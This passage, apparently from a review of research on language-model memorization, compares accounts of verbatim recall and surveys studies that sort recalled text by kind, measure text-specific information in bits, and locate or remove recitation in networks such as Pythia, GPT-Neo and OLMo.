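von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained Llama 3.2 models to fill in a missing passage from the text on both sides. The text after a gap adds constraints on what can go in it, so it should help a model that reconstructs the passage. But the text after the gap was not enough for exact recall, which still depended strongly on the text before it. This looks more like a chain that runs in one direction.

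Other experiments support the claim that models use the same machinery for memorized prose and for language in general. In *Memorization Sinks*, the researchers also tried to remove the repeated children's stories and the random token sequences from their small models by switching off selected neurons. Removing the stories damaged the models' general performance more than removing the random sequences did. We would expect this if a model partly reconstructs prose but has to learn random sequences by rote. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a simple linear network learns to reuse its general features for memorized text.

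Researchers have suppressed recitation in larger models without destroying all their other abilities. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the weights of OLMo-2-7B, keeping the components that matter most across many texts and removing those that matter little on average. The share of memorized passages that the model recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The model kept 95–106% of its original scores on tests of logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on questions that required factual recall and 66–74% on mathematics. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

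Huang and colleagues were therefore right that removing a model's ability to recite harms its other abilities, but it harms some more than others. Reciting overlaps much more with recalling facts and doing arithmetic than with logical reasoning, so "general capabilities" is too broad a term for what models use to recite.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports a stronger result for Pythia. Setting a tiny fraction of the weights to zero stopped nearly all recitation of the memorized sequences sampled, with little effect on the model's predictions for other training sequences. This worked in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, including sizes that Huang and colleagues had studied. The result is hard to reconcile with their claim that recitation is thoroughly intertwined with general ability.

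Stopping a model from reciting texts by disabling a few weights does not show that those weights contained the texts, since disabling one necessary step is enough to stop a recital. In Huang and colleagues' tests of unlearning, small changes to the prompt often brought back text that had seemed to be gone.

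## The case that recall is of several kinds, or a mixture

A language model can continue both a list of consecutive numbers and a page of the Bible word for word, and the usual test counts both as verbatim recall if they were in the training data. But the model can continue the list by following the pattern, with little need for memory. Some researchers therefore sort recalled texts into kinds and look for a separate explanation of each. Others treat every case of recall as a mixture of prediction and memory, and try to measure each part.

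### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth and colleagues proposed a sorting in 2024 that several later studies use. They based it on everyday descriptions of human memory. People recite a quotation that they have learned by repetition, reconstruct a passage from its general pattern, and occasionally recollect something after a single exposure. For models, they apply these rules in order:

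1. If the suffix occurs more than five times in the training data, recalling it is *recitation*.
2. If the suffix is rarer but the sequence repeats itself or counts in regular steps, recalling it is *reconstruction*.
3. Recalling anything else is *recollection*.

"Recitation" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary English. One example of recitation is a New Testament verse listing kinds of sinners, which occurs 175 times. The reconstructed sequences include the numbers from 181 to 202 and headings for successive seasons of the Turkish Third Football League. A description of Revava, an Israeli settlement, counts as recollection because it occurs only twice and follows no simple pattern.

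They applied the rules to a public list of all the sequences that the Pythia models recalled in the 32-token test:

| Parameters | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 362,550 (88.1%) | 30,430 (7.4%) | 18,468 (4.5%) |
| 1 billion | 878,456 (85.0%) | 49,253 (4.8%) | 105,163 (10.2%) |
| 12 billion | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

The largest model recited about four times as many sequences as the smallest and recollected more than 13 times as many, but it reconstructed fewer than twice as many. Small models can evidently continue simple patterns almost as well as large ones, so extra size mainly helps with text that a model has to remember.

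The percentages in the table are calculated from Prashanth and colleagues' counts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, they print 84.56%, 4.10% and 11.34%, which don't match the counts and are probably a mistake. The difference matters because they report a sudden rise in reconstruction near the end of training and suggest that the model had learned to handle more complex templates. The counts show no such rise. The model gained between 7,400 and 8,200 reconstructed sequences in each seventh of training after the first.

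"Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" tested whether the three kinds are more than labels by using features such as perplexity and the number of copies to predict which sequences Pythia would recall. Separate statistical models for the three kinds generally did better than a single model for all sequences. They also did better than models based on a three-way split chosen by a computer search. However, their predictions for recollection included many false alarms.

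The features also affected different kinds of recall differently. Extra copies made recall more likely for rare sequences, but hardly mattered once a sequence had more than five copies. An unpredictable prefix made every kind of recall more likely except reconstruction. Prashanth and colleagues explain that an unusual prefix often has only one continuation and so identifies it, whereas an ordinary prefix may begin a common template.

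Recollection is the weak point of the scheme because it covers whatever the other two rules leave over. Some recollected sequences are unlikely to be rare. One comes from the Gospel of Luke and includes the words "Strive to enter through the narrow door". It has four exact copies in the training data, but the Gospel exists in many translations and publishers format the verse numbers differently, so the model may have seen the passage many times in slightly different forms.

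Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes the small differences between such versions. But near-duplicates of a passage also strengthen a model's memory of it, as Shilov and colleagues showed with their inserted sequences. The model memorized the text even when they spread the changes so evenly that a search for long exact matches would miss the copies. A count of four exact copies may therefore be a poor measure of how often a passage appeared in training.

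### Sorting recitals by their attention patterns

If the three kinds involve different processes, the difference should be visible inside the model. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for it in the attention layers of three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters.

When a model processes a 64-token sequence, each attention head computes how strongly every token draws on every earlier token. These attention weights form a 64-by-64 table. If a sequence repeats itself, the table has a diagonal streak, because each token draws on the matching token in the earlier repetition. Dentan and colleagues treated these tables as images and trained small image-recognition networks to tell which class a sequence belonged to. They used the networks' accuracy to measure how well the classes matched differences in attention.

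They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a network finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns a sequence to that class. They scored each sorting by the class with the lowest F1. Prashanth and colleagues' three kinds, plus a fourth class for sequences the model does not recall, scored 64.7%.

Dentan and colleagues compared 54 ways of sorting text, and the best scored 89.0%. It divides recalled text into only two kinds, "guess" and "recall", and puts text that the model does not recall in a third class. A sequence counts as a guess if it follows a repeating or counting pattern, or if its suffix largely repeats its prefix. They test the second condition with standard measures of overlapping wording, requiring a score of at least one half. All other recalled sequences count as recall, whether they have two copies or a thousand.

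The two scores are not directly comparable because sorting into three classes is easier than sorting into four. When rescaled so that random guessing scores 0% and perfect sorting scores 100%, they become about 53% and 84%. Most of the improvement comes from ignoring the number of copies. The score is still 87.7% with Prashanth and colleagues' narrow definition of reconstruction and everything else merged into one class.

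Dentan and colleagues also traced the networks' decisions back to particular attention weights. In the 12-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the lower layers mattered most for guesses, peaking at layer 6. The attention weights there link the suffix to similar material in the prefix. The last few layers mattered most for recall, and the relevant weights link each token to the few just before it. The middle layers mattered most for text that the model does not recall.

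The link to recent tokens agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that many recited tokens depend on the words just before them. But Dentan and colleagues did not change any attention weights to see whether recall would fail, and they did not examine the MLP layers. Their results show where the two kinds of recall look different, which may not be where the model produces the recalled text.

The "guess" category is also narrower than its name suggests, because the rule only checks whether the suffix resembles the prefix. It doesn't check whether a control model could predict the suffix, so a paragraph of stock phrases that never repeats itself counts as recall, even if it is easy to guess.

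Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a separate kind and that memorization after only a few exposures may be an illusion, but their own results are less clear-cut. The networks got 67% of 144,000 test predictions for recollected sequences right, where chance would be 25%. They misclassified 18% as reconstruction and 9% as recitation. Sorting recalled text by number of copies alone, with a cutoff at five, scored 80.8%. Rare and much-copied text therefore differ visibly in the attention weights, although this may be because they are different sorts of writing.

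### Whether rare texts are a separate kind

In September 2026, Florian Eichin and colleagues gave a reason to treat recollection as a separate kind of recall. Their study, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examines how training builds and weakens a model's memory of a text.

Training moves all of a model's weights a little at a time. For any sequence, one can calculate the direction in which the weights would have to move for the model to predict it better. One can then compare this with the direction in which some other text moves them. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, which Eichin and colleagues call alignment, runs from −1 to 1. The loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the sequence, and it changes as follows:

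change in loss = −(sensitivity of the sequence) × (size of the weight change) × (alignment)

Training on the other text also improves the prediction of the sequence if the alignment is positive, worsens it if the alignment is negative, and has no effect on it if the alignment is zero.

Eichin and colleagues calculated alignments for 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences in each model, and for the same numbers of common and rare sequences that the model did not recall. In Pythia-1B, memorized sequences were unusually well aligned with the weight changes they caused. This alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences and about 0.25 for recollected ones, compared with about 0.18 for those the model did not recall.

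The two kinds of memorized text differed more in how the rest of the training data affected them. The alignment with other data turned negative early in training and kept falling for recited sequences, but stayed near zero for recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that other training constantly overwrites the model's memory of recited text, so the model needs more copies to restore it. They think recollected text lies in a part of the space of possible weights that other training hardly disturbs, so a few copies are enough.

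This is compatible with Dentan and colleagues' findings. A model could use the same attention patterns to recall two texts even if later training damages its memory of one more than the other.

The studies also used different samples. Dentan and colleagues included code, and much of the code that counts as recollection is nearly a template. One of their examples is a list of file paths that all end in "go_default_library". It has five copies and does not fit the strict definition of a repeating pattern, so it counts as recollection, although most of the suffix repeats the prefix. Eichin and colleagues filtered out code, repetitive text and sequences with more than five digits, which left mostly ordinary English. Their filters would have removed much of the material that Dentan and colleagues' networks classified as guessing. However, Eichin and colleagues used only 32 sequences, while Dentan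 and colleagues used thousands from each class.

Both studies count exact copies, so neither shows how rare its rare texts were. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, suggest that many texts with few exact copies are quite ordinary. They compare how probable a suffix is after its own prefix with how probable it is, on average, after unrelated prefixes. If a model would readily write "John Doe" after many different openings, writing it after "The murder was committed by" is weak evidence of memory. They applied this test to a set of sequences that each occur exactly once in the training data and found that about 40% were common in this sense. The test could also fail to class a much-copied license as memorized if it follows many different openings, although a model can only know the license from having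 seen it.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues write in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) that when a model appears to have memorized text after a single exposure, it is often reconstructing templates or frequent patterns. Three of them also worked on the 2024 paper that introduced recollection as a category.

Rare text also turns up outside Pythia. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines how often models copy 50 or more tokens from their training data in ordinary use. Among the texts that Comma, an open model, wrote without a prompt and that contained such a copy, 18% had a longest copy whose first 50 tokens occurred only once in the training data. These counts also include only exact matches, so some of the 18% may have near-duplicates in the training data.

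There is also a simpler explanation for the difference Eichin and colleagues found. Suppose a model's predictions of a text have stopped getting better or worse. Each copy of the text still pulls the weights toward it, so the rest of training must pull them away by the same total amount. That opposing pull must be strong for a text with 500 copies and very weak for a text with two. Recited text would then meet more resistance than recollected text even if the model stored both in the same way.

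The sequences the model did not recall also had alignments near zero with other data, so being left undisturbed can't explain why the model learned one rare text and not another, though it may help a memory last. Eichin and colleagues also had to approximate the training process. They simulated a single weight change at each saved checkpoint, using data from the end of training, and left out the part of each change that carries over from earlier batches.

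There is therefore good evidence for two kinds of recalled text, text that a model can continue from a pattern and text that it has to remember, but not for a third. Experiments with new texts would test this better, because researchers can make sure that no near-duplicates exist. When Huang and colleagues inserted such passages into the training data once, even a 6.9-billion-parameter model recalled only about 12 tokens on average. That is evidence against recollection after a single exposure, at least for ordinary passages and models of that size.

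### Prediction plus a stored remainder

Schemes that sort recall into kinds put a whole sequence into one class, although most sequences contain some tokens that are easy to predict and some that are hard. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, give the example "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Any competent model can predict "is" after "phone number", but only a model trained on the number is likely to produce the digits.

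One can separate the two contributions by comparing the trained model with a control model that never saw the text:

text-specific information = Σ [log₂ *p*(trained model) − log₂ *p*(control model)]

The sum runs over all the tokens of the text, and each *p* is the probability that a model gives to the correct token, given the correct preceding tokens. The result is in bits. A token contributes 0 bits if both models give it the same probability, and 4 bits if training has raised its probability from 1/16 to 1.

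Take an invented passage of 50 tokens. The control model gives 20 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 30 a probability of 1/16. At −log₂ *p* bits per token, the easy tokens take about 0.15 bits each and the hard ones take 4:

20 × 0.15 + 30 × 4 ≈ 123 bits

Training has to supply all 123 bits to make the model certain of every token. Greedy decoding needs less, because a token with a probability above one half is always the top choice. Raising the 30 hard tokens from 1/16 to just over 1/2 takes a little more than 3 bits each, so about 90 bits are enough for greedy decoding to reproduce every token.

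Suppose the 50 tokens are shuffled and the control model needs 12 bits for each. The shuffled passage then takes 600 bits, nearly five times as many as the original. In the original order, the control model was confident of only 20 tokens, but general knowledge of the language still supplied 477 of the 600 bits, or about 80%. Even for the hard tokens, this knowledge reduced the choice from the equivalent of 4,096 equally likely options to 16, much as story and rhyme narrow the choice of words for Rubin's ballad singers.

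This is also why the share of tokens that a control model predicts correctly can greatly understate how much general knowledge contributes. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, that share was a quarter.

Figures for real books are similar in size. To decide when a passage counts as memorized, Cooper and colleagues measured the probability Llama 3.1 70B assigns to 50-token passages from books that cannot have been in its training data. Their thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or about 90 to 70 bits. Because the thresholds reflect the most predictable unseen passages, a typical passage from a novel would take more bits.

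Zhang and colleagues compared a trained model with a reference model token by token, across twelve combinations of models and datasets and 1.72 million tokens. The reference model had less exposure to the texts and was used in place of a strict control. The top 10% of tokens accounted for between 30% and 89% of the trained model's total advantage, counting only tokens where it had one. In one combination, which used mathematics problems, the trained model was ahead for an average of only 1.64 tokens in a row. We would expect this uneven spread if training mainly supplied what the reference model could not predict.

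In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues knew which sequences each Pythia model had trained on. They tested whether comparing two models could identify the tokens that gained most from training on the sequence. The comparison scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the trained model's confidence alone scored 0.48. A model can give equal confidence to a word it remembers and a word that is easy to guess, so confidence alone does not distinguish them.

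If every recital mixes stored text with reconstruction, the kinds of recall that Prashanth and colleagues describe are regions on a scale of how much text-specific information the model needs. A counting list requires almost none, while a software license may require hundreds of bits, which the model can learn over many copies. The rare texts that a model recalls should therefore be ones that require little such information, and Prashanth and colleagues found that rare sequences were more likely to be memorized if they contained no rare tokens.

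But the number of bits in a text does not fully predict how hard it is to learn, as Speicher and colleagues' two-letter strings show.

### What a count of bits leaves open

The result depends on what the control model has seen. Suppose a license occurs 1,000 times in the training data and researchers remove only one copy before training the control model. The control model will still recite the license, and the text-specific information will be close to zero. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they call recitation might disappear under such a definition. To measure everything the original model learned from the license, the researchers would have to remove all copies and near-duplicates.

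In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, and the reference model completed 1.2%. The comparison can't show whether the reference model guessed standard code or had seen nearly identical functions in its own training data.

Morris and colleagues have a related problem when they measure memorization of ordinary text. Their reference model is a larger one trained on a superset of the same data. If both models have memorized a passage, the method counts it as general knowledge and so will tend to underestimate memorization.

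Even with a perfect control model, a count of bits does not show how the model stored them. The 123 bits in the example could be 30 separate links, each leading from a few words to the next, as in rote recall. They could also be a handful of facts, such as who the characters are and where they are going, each making several words easier to predict. Each token's probability could be the same in both cases, and the formula would then give the same result.

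Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that a large difference at one token does not prove that the model memorized that token, because it may have learned something more widely useful. For example, a model can learn the narrator's name from a novel, which helps it recite the novel but also answer questions about the plot.

The formula can't show that a recital is a mixture. It counts the 20 easy tokens as general knowledge because the control model could predict them. But the trained model might have stored all 50 tokens as a sequence and looked up the easy ones along with the rest, and its score would still be about 123 bits. To find out whether the model predicts the easy tokens or looks them up, researchers have to interfere with its internal states during a recital and see which tokens change.

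## Where in the network verbatim recall takes place

If a model looks up a passage when it recites it, some part of the network must hold that passage. Researchers can search for that part, remove it and see what else the model loses. On the strongest storage view, texts are localized in particular weights, so removing the right ones should stop the model from reciting one text and do little other harm. On the reconstruction view, a model recites with the same machinery it uses for all its writing, so any change that stops a recital should also damage its general ability.

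A model could also have parts that it needs to recite any text but hardly needs for anything else. Removing them would stop recitation and leave other abilities mostly intact, which would seem to support the storage view even if these parts held no text. It therefore matters whether an experiment stops the model from reciting one text or all texts.

### An attention head that picks out rare words

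In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) tested the 12-layer, 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open model, on 13,450 passages from its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 442 of them. They compared these with passages for which it got at most the first ten tokens of the continuation right.

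Researchers computed the gradient of the loss for each passage, which shows how much a small change to each weight would affect the model's predictions. Memorized passages had smaller gradients overall because the model already predicted them well, but their gradients were concentrated in the lower layers, which process the text first. The gradients of the other passages were larger in the higher layers. Partly recalled passages fell in between.

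The researchers then looked for weights that specifically affect memorized passages. They computed which weight changes would make a memorized passage less likely without changing the model's predictions for other passages. An attention head in the second layer stood out. It attends mainly to rare words. When the model is about to continue a passage, this head draws on words in the prefix such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", and much less on punctuation. A token's frequency and the attention the head gives it had a correlation of −0.97.

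Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. If so, the attention head helps identify the passage but need not contain its wording, since the rare words don't include the ordinary words between them.

They also trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients to make memorized passages less likely. After ten training steps, this reduced verbatim recall at least as much as training all the weights and changed the model's other continuations less. Training a random 0.1% did not work. Even so, they found it hard to remove memorized passages without affecting other text, and describe memorization as spread over many layers and components. Activation patching identified different components than the gradients had. Many of the memorized passages are boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up forms and a trademark notice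 from Major League Baseball, so the head may matter less for speeches or novels.

### Testing the search methods

The two studies that Huang and colleagues call mixed evidence on where models store long passages don't really conflict. Stoehr and colleagues point to attention heads. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, point to MLP layers, but they searched only those layers because they assumed, based on earlier research, that models store memorized data there.

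Chang and colleagues mainly wanted to check whether search methods find the right place in the network. For their first test, they took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they randomly picked a small share of the neurons (individual units) in a model's MLP layers. They trained only the weights attached to those neurons until the model had memorized the sentence, then ran five search methods to see which would find the chosen neurons.

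All five methods did much better than chance. The best one looks for the smallest set of neurons with which the model can still recite the sentence. When the researchers had stored a text in 0.1% of the neurons and let the method pick 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the right ones in three of four models, whereas a random choice would have found about 0.5% of them. This shows that the method can find a text stored in a few neurons, but not that models normally store texts this way, because the researchers had put these texts there.

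For the second test, they used passages that models had memorized in ordinary training. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons that the best method identified for a passage, then measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 57 percentage points for the target passage and by 5 points for other memorized passages. In Pythia-6.9B, it fell by 58 points for the target passage and 15 for the others. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

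The neurons are therefore important to the target passage, but they also contribute to other passages, often related ones. Switching off the neurons for one mailing address made GPT-2 XL worse at recalling other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The search may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no method could separate them completely. Chang and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

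They also checked whether GPT-2 XL keeps a passage in a single layer. Switching off about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers disrupted recall of the target passage much more than switching off the same number in one layer. The only exception was a layer near the bottom of the network, where switching off 300 neurons also badly damaged recall of other passages. These results count against the idea that a passage is stored in one place, but they fit a memory that is spread over many layers and still partly specific to the passage.

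### Starting a recital and continuing it

To recite a text, a model has to do at least two things: start on the memorized wording and then stay on it. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked whether GPT-Neo 125M uses different parts of its network for these two tasks. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that are enough to produce a particular behavior.

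The researchers started with 4,047 memorized passages from Wikipedia and shortened each prefix until the model no longer continued as in the training data. One shortened prefix ended by describing a man as "a South Korean fencer", where the training text has a full stop but the model predicted "who". To find the circuit that starts a recitation, they compared such prefixes with similar ones after which the model did predict the memorized token. To find the circuit that continues one, they gave the model the same prefix twice, followed once by the memorized token and once by the token the model had predicted instead.

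They found a circuit of 141 connections for starting and one of only 14 for continuing, out of about 32,500 in the model. Then they tested each circuit on the other task. When they replaced the information passing through the 141 starting connections, the share of continuing cases in which the model chose the memorized token fell from 97% to about 13%, as low as when they changed the whole input. Replacing the information in the 14 continuing connections had only 41% of the full effect on starting. A larger continuing circuit, also with 141 connections, had 73%, so the difference in size explains only part of the asymmetry.

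The results suggest that starting a recital takes more than continuing one, but they do not show two separate circuits, because the starting connections work for both tasks. The circuits themselves are also uncertain. The circuit for starting had from 141 to several thousand connections, depending on how the researchers measured success. The circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced the information on the connections with zeros or averages instead of information from a matching text. Many of the passages are also formulaic biographies of athletes. A model can predict "He" after "is a Polish weightlifter." without having memorized the article, so the continuing circuit may partly reflect ordinary prediction.

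Disrupting the 14 connections in the small circuit for continuing also reduced recall of other kinds of text. The share of memorized tokens that the model chose fell from 90.5% to 4.5% on ordinary web pages and from 77.6% to 10.2% on computer code. The researchers had found these connections using Wikipedia articles, so the connections are unlikely to hold the wording of web pages and code as well. Restoring them in a disrupted model brought back only a little of the recall. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger starts recitals while the texts are spread through the model, which would explain why recitals are easy to stop and hard to produce. They acknowledge that disrupting the connections may also simply favor other tokens.

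### Why weights that few texts use look flat

Merullo and colleagues did not look for the weights behind particular passages. Instead, they divided a model's weights according to how widely the model uses them, based on the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss on a text is at its lowest point. Moving the weights a small distance *d* in some direction then raises it by about

½ × curvature × *d*²

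If *d* is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in a direction with a curvature of 100, but by only 0.005 in one with a curvature of 1. Earlier research had found that memorized examples have unusually high curvature in some directions, because a slight change to the weights can disrupt their recall.

Looking for memorized texts in the directions with the highest curvature works only for one text at a time, because a direction that is sharply curved for one text looks almost flat when averaged over many. For example, suppose each of 1,000 memorized texts has a curvature of 100 in its own direction, which has no effect on the other 999. All of them also depend on a shared direction, perhaps for grammar, with a curvature of 5. Averaged over the 1,000 texts, each private direction has a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1, while the shared direction still has 5.

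Merullo and colleagues conclude that removing the flattest directions should remove recitation first. Computing the curvature of a whole language model exactly is impractical, so they use an established approximation for one weight matrix at a time:

1. They run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. They record the list of numbers that enters the matrix at each token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that come out.
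2. They break the inputs down into patterns *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, each with a strength *μ* that is high if the pattern is common and strong. They break the gradients down into output patterns *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, each with a strength *λ* that is high if the loss depends heavily on that pattern.
3. They rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of patterns. The component for *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* responds to the input pattern *vⱼ* by adding some amount of the output pattern *uᵢ*. Its average curvature is roughly *λᵢ* × *μⱼ*.
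4. They keep the components with the highest curvature until these make up a chosen share of the total. They set the others to zero and put the matrix back together.

Suppose a small matrix has two output strengths, 10 and 1, and two input strengths, 8 and 2. Multiplying each output strength by each input strength gives the curvatures of its four components, 80, 20, 8 and 2, which add up to 110. The first component alone is enough to keep 60% of the total, because 80/110 is about 73%, so the edit removes the other three. A component that serves only one passage usually responds to a rare input pattern, so it has low curvature and is among the first removed.

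Before editing the model, the researchers checked whether memorized text uses the flatter components more. At one layer of OLMo-2-7B, memorized text activated the flattest half of the components 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the least flat tenth 26% more strongly. Both kinds of text therefore use the same components, but in different proportions.

### What the edit removes

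In OLMo-2-7B, Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three weight matrices in each of MLP layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32, and kept 60% of the curvature. They used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, but the edit does not require a list of texts to remove. They tested it on other passages from the training data, with 48-token suffixes, and on famous historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens.

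The table compares the result with two other edits. One splits a matrix by its singular values, which depend only on the weights. The other, Balanced Subnet, uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off.

| OLMo-2-7B | Exact recital, training text | Exact recital, quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
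| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

Neither Balanced Subnet nor the curvature edit targets a single text. Balanced Subnet learned from web text and worked well on other web text, but the model still recited most of the quotations. The weights it edits therefore matter more for some kinds of memorized text than for others. The curvature edit worked on both kinds, which suggests that it removes something that recitation generally depends on.

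The rise in perplexity means that the average probability of the correct token in ordinary text fell from about 5.3% to 4.4%. The edited model kept its logical reasoning but lost up to about a quarter of its score on factual questions and up to about a third in mathematics. The factual losses came when it had to answer from memory. On questions that included a text containing the answer, it kept 93–99% of its original scores.

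One arithmetic problem was to find the total number of sheep in three cities. The original and edited models wrote the same reasoning, and both correctly worked out that the cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model then gave the total as 260, but the edited model gave 220. On a harder set of test questions, the edited model scored 15.8% in mathematics, down from 23.4% before the edit, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

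Facts that appear in more texts seem to survive the edit better. The edited model named a country's largest city almost as well as before, but its score for naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. This fits the idea that the edit removes what few texts use, since many more texts mention large cities than any particular executive.

Recitation can thus be largely separated from logical reasoning, but not cleanly from factual recall or arithmetic. This counts against the simplest version of each view. If reciting used all of a model's general abilities, the edit should have impaired reasoning too, and the model should still be able to add if the removed weights held only memorized passages.

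It is unclear why the edit impairs arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues think the model may have memorized sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few texts require. The edit would remove either one because the model rarely uses it. Low curvature is therefore a sign that the model rarely uses a component, but it doesn't prove that the component stores a text.

The figures also exaggerate how separate reciting and reasoning are, because exact recital is a demanding test. If each token independently had a 93% chance of being right, the model would recite 48 tokens correctly only about 3% of the time. A reasoning question usually needs just one correct answer, in any wording. The edited model reproduced only 8.8% of the training passages even approximately, but this does not show how much of the wording was gone, because one early mistake can cause errors in the rest of a passage.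 The quotations did not necessarily survive better than the training passages, since fewer tokens are easier to recite exactly. A chance of about 80% per token is enough to get eight tokens right 17% of the time.

The researchers also tried their edit on image classifiers, where it separated memorization from other abilities much more cleanly. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a classifier can only learn by rote. After the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. It also became better at classifying new images. The random labels were useless for anything else, so removing them did no harm. A passage of English contains words and facts that a model can use elsewhere, which may be why the same kind of edit does more damage in a language model.

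### Early layers, late layers and model families

The studies disagree about which layers matter. Stoehr and colleagues' gradients point to the lower layers, while Dentan and colleagues found the attention patterns most typical of recall in the last few layers. They also cite Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), who reduced recitation with little loss of performance by switching off attention in the highest layers.

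Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers identify a memorized passage and later ones turn the result into words. They measured the probability of the correct token at each layer. It rose slowly through the early layers and jumped in the later ones for both memorized and other text, so the late jump seems to be part of producing text in general. When they added random noise to the models' states at the first layer, later layers corrected part of it, but less for memorized sequences. This would make sense if verbatim recall depends on details that the early layers must compute correctly.

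Chen and colleagues also compared attention heads across their 20 models. They replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and checked how much of the recited text changed. For each kind of text, they listed the 20% of heads that mattered most. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of heads on both by the number on at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%.

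In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the lists of important heads for two passages of the same kind overlapped by 97% on average, but the lists for two different kinds of text overlapped by only 22%. In Pythia-12B, the figures were 68% and 15%. The important heads therefore depend much more on the kind of text than on the particular passage. The lists for different kinds of text overlapped less in larger models.

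Few attention heads mattered for every kind of text. Two of the 128 heads in Pythia-1B did, and none in Pythia-12B did. This agrees with *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, which reports that disabling a single attention head could stop recital in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. Only small models may have a single head that all recitals need, although 1.4% of the heads in the large OLMo-3 model mattered for every kind of text. The model may need some of these heads to write any text, not just to recite it.

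Models in the same family had their important heads in similar layers, whatever their size, but the layers differed between families. In Pythia-12B, the heads that mattered for most kinds of text became steadily rarer after the early-middle layers, while OLMo-2-13B had more of them in later layers. StarCoder, trained only on code, differed most from the other models. Chen and colleagues conclude that the way a model is trained affects where recall takes place, so the locations found in Pythia may be a poor guide to those in other models.

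### Why stopping a recital does not show where the text is

The edits of OLMo-2-7B show that an edit can stop recitals without revealing where the passages are stored. The curvature edit changed layers 23 to 25 and the singular-value edit changed only layer 21, yet they stopped almost the same share of recitals. If the passages were stored in layers 23 to 25, the singular-value edit stopped the model from reciting them without changing those layers. The passages may be spread over all these layers, or a recital may have to pass through each of them.

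The weights that contribute most to learning a text are not always the best ones to remove to stop its recital. In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin and colleagues estimated how much each weight in Pythia had contributed to learning the memorized sequences. The biggest contributions came from the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. But setting these weights to zero damaged the model's predictions for other text as quickly as it stopped recital. The researchers therefore excluded the embeddings when choosing which weights to remove. In Pythia-1B, removing at most about 20,000 of the billion weights stopped recital.

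Even then, the memorized sequences had shaped the MLP layers most, but most of the weights whose removal stopped recital were in attention layers. This would make sense if, as Lasy and colleagues hypothesize, the MLP layers hold much of the wording and attention supplies the cue for it. Eichin and colleagues see their result as evidence that they found the memories, but they acknowledge that they don't know how the intervention affects the model's other predictions.

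Edits that train weights, as Stoehr and colleagues' did, are even harder to interpret, because training can add something new as well as remove something old. Suppose a model has learned that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Researchers could train a later layer to make the model answer "Cork" without changing the weights that hold "Dublin". Chang and colleagues cite research on facts which found that an edit's success is unrelated to whether it targets the place where a search method locates the fact. They therefore based their first test of the search methods on sentences whose place in the model they already knew, instead of judging the methods by how well edits worked.

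A more convincing test would be to copy weights from the trained model into a control model. If a small set of weights holds a passage, the control model should recite it after receiving them. Huang and colleagues made similar transfers between models, but they moved internal states, which the trained model had already computed from the prompt.

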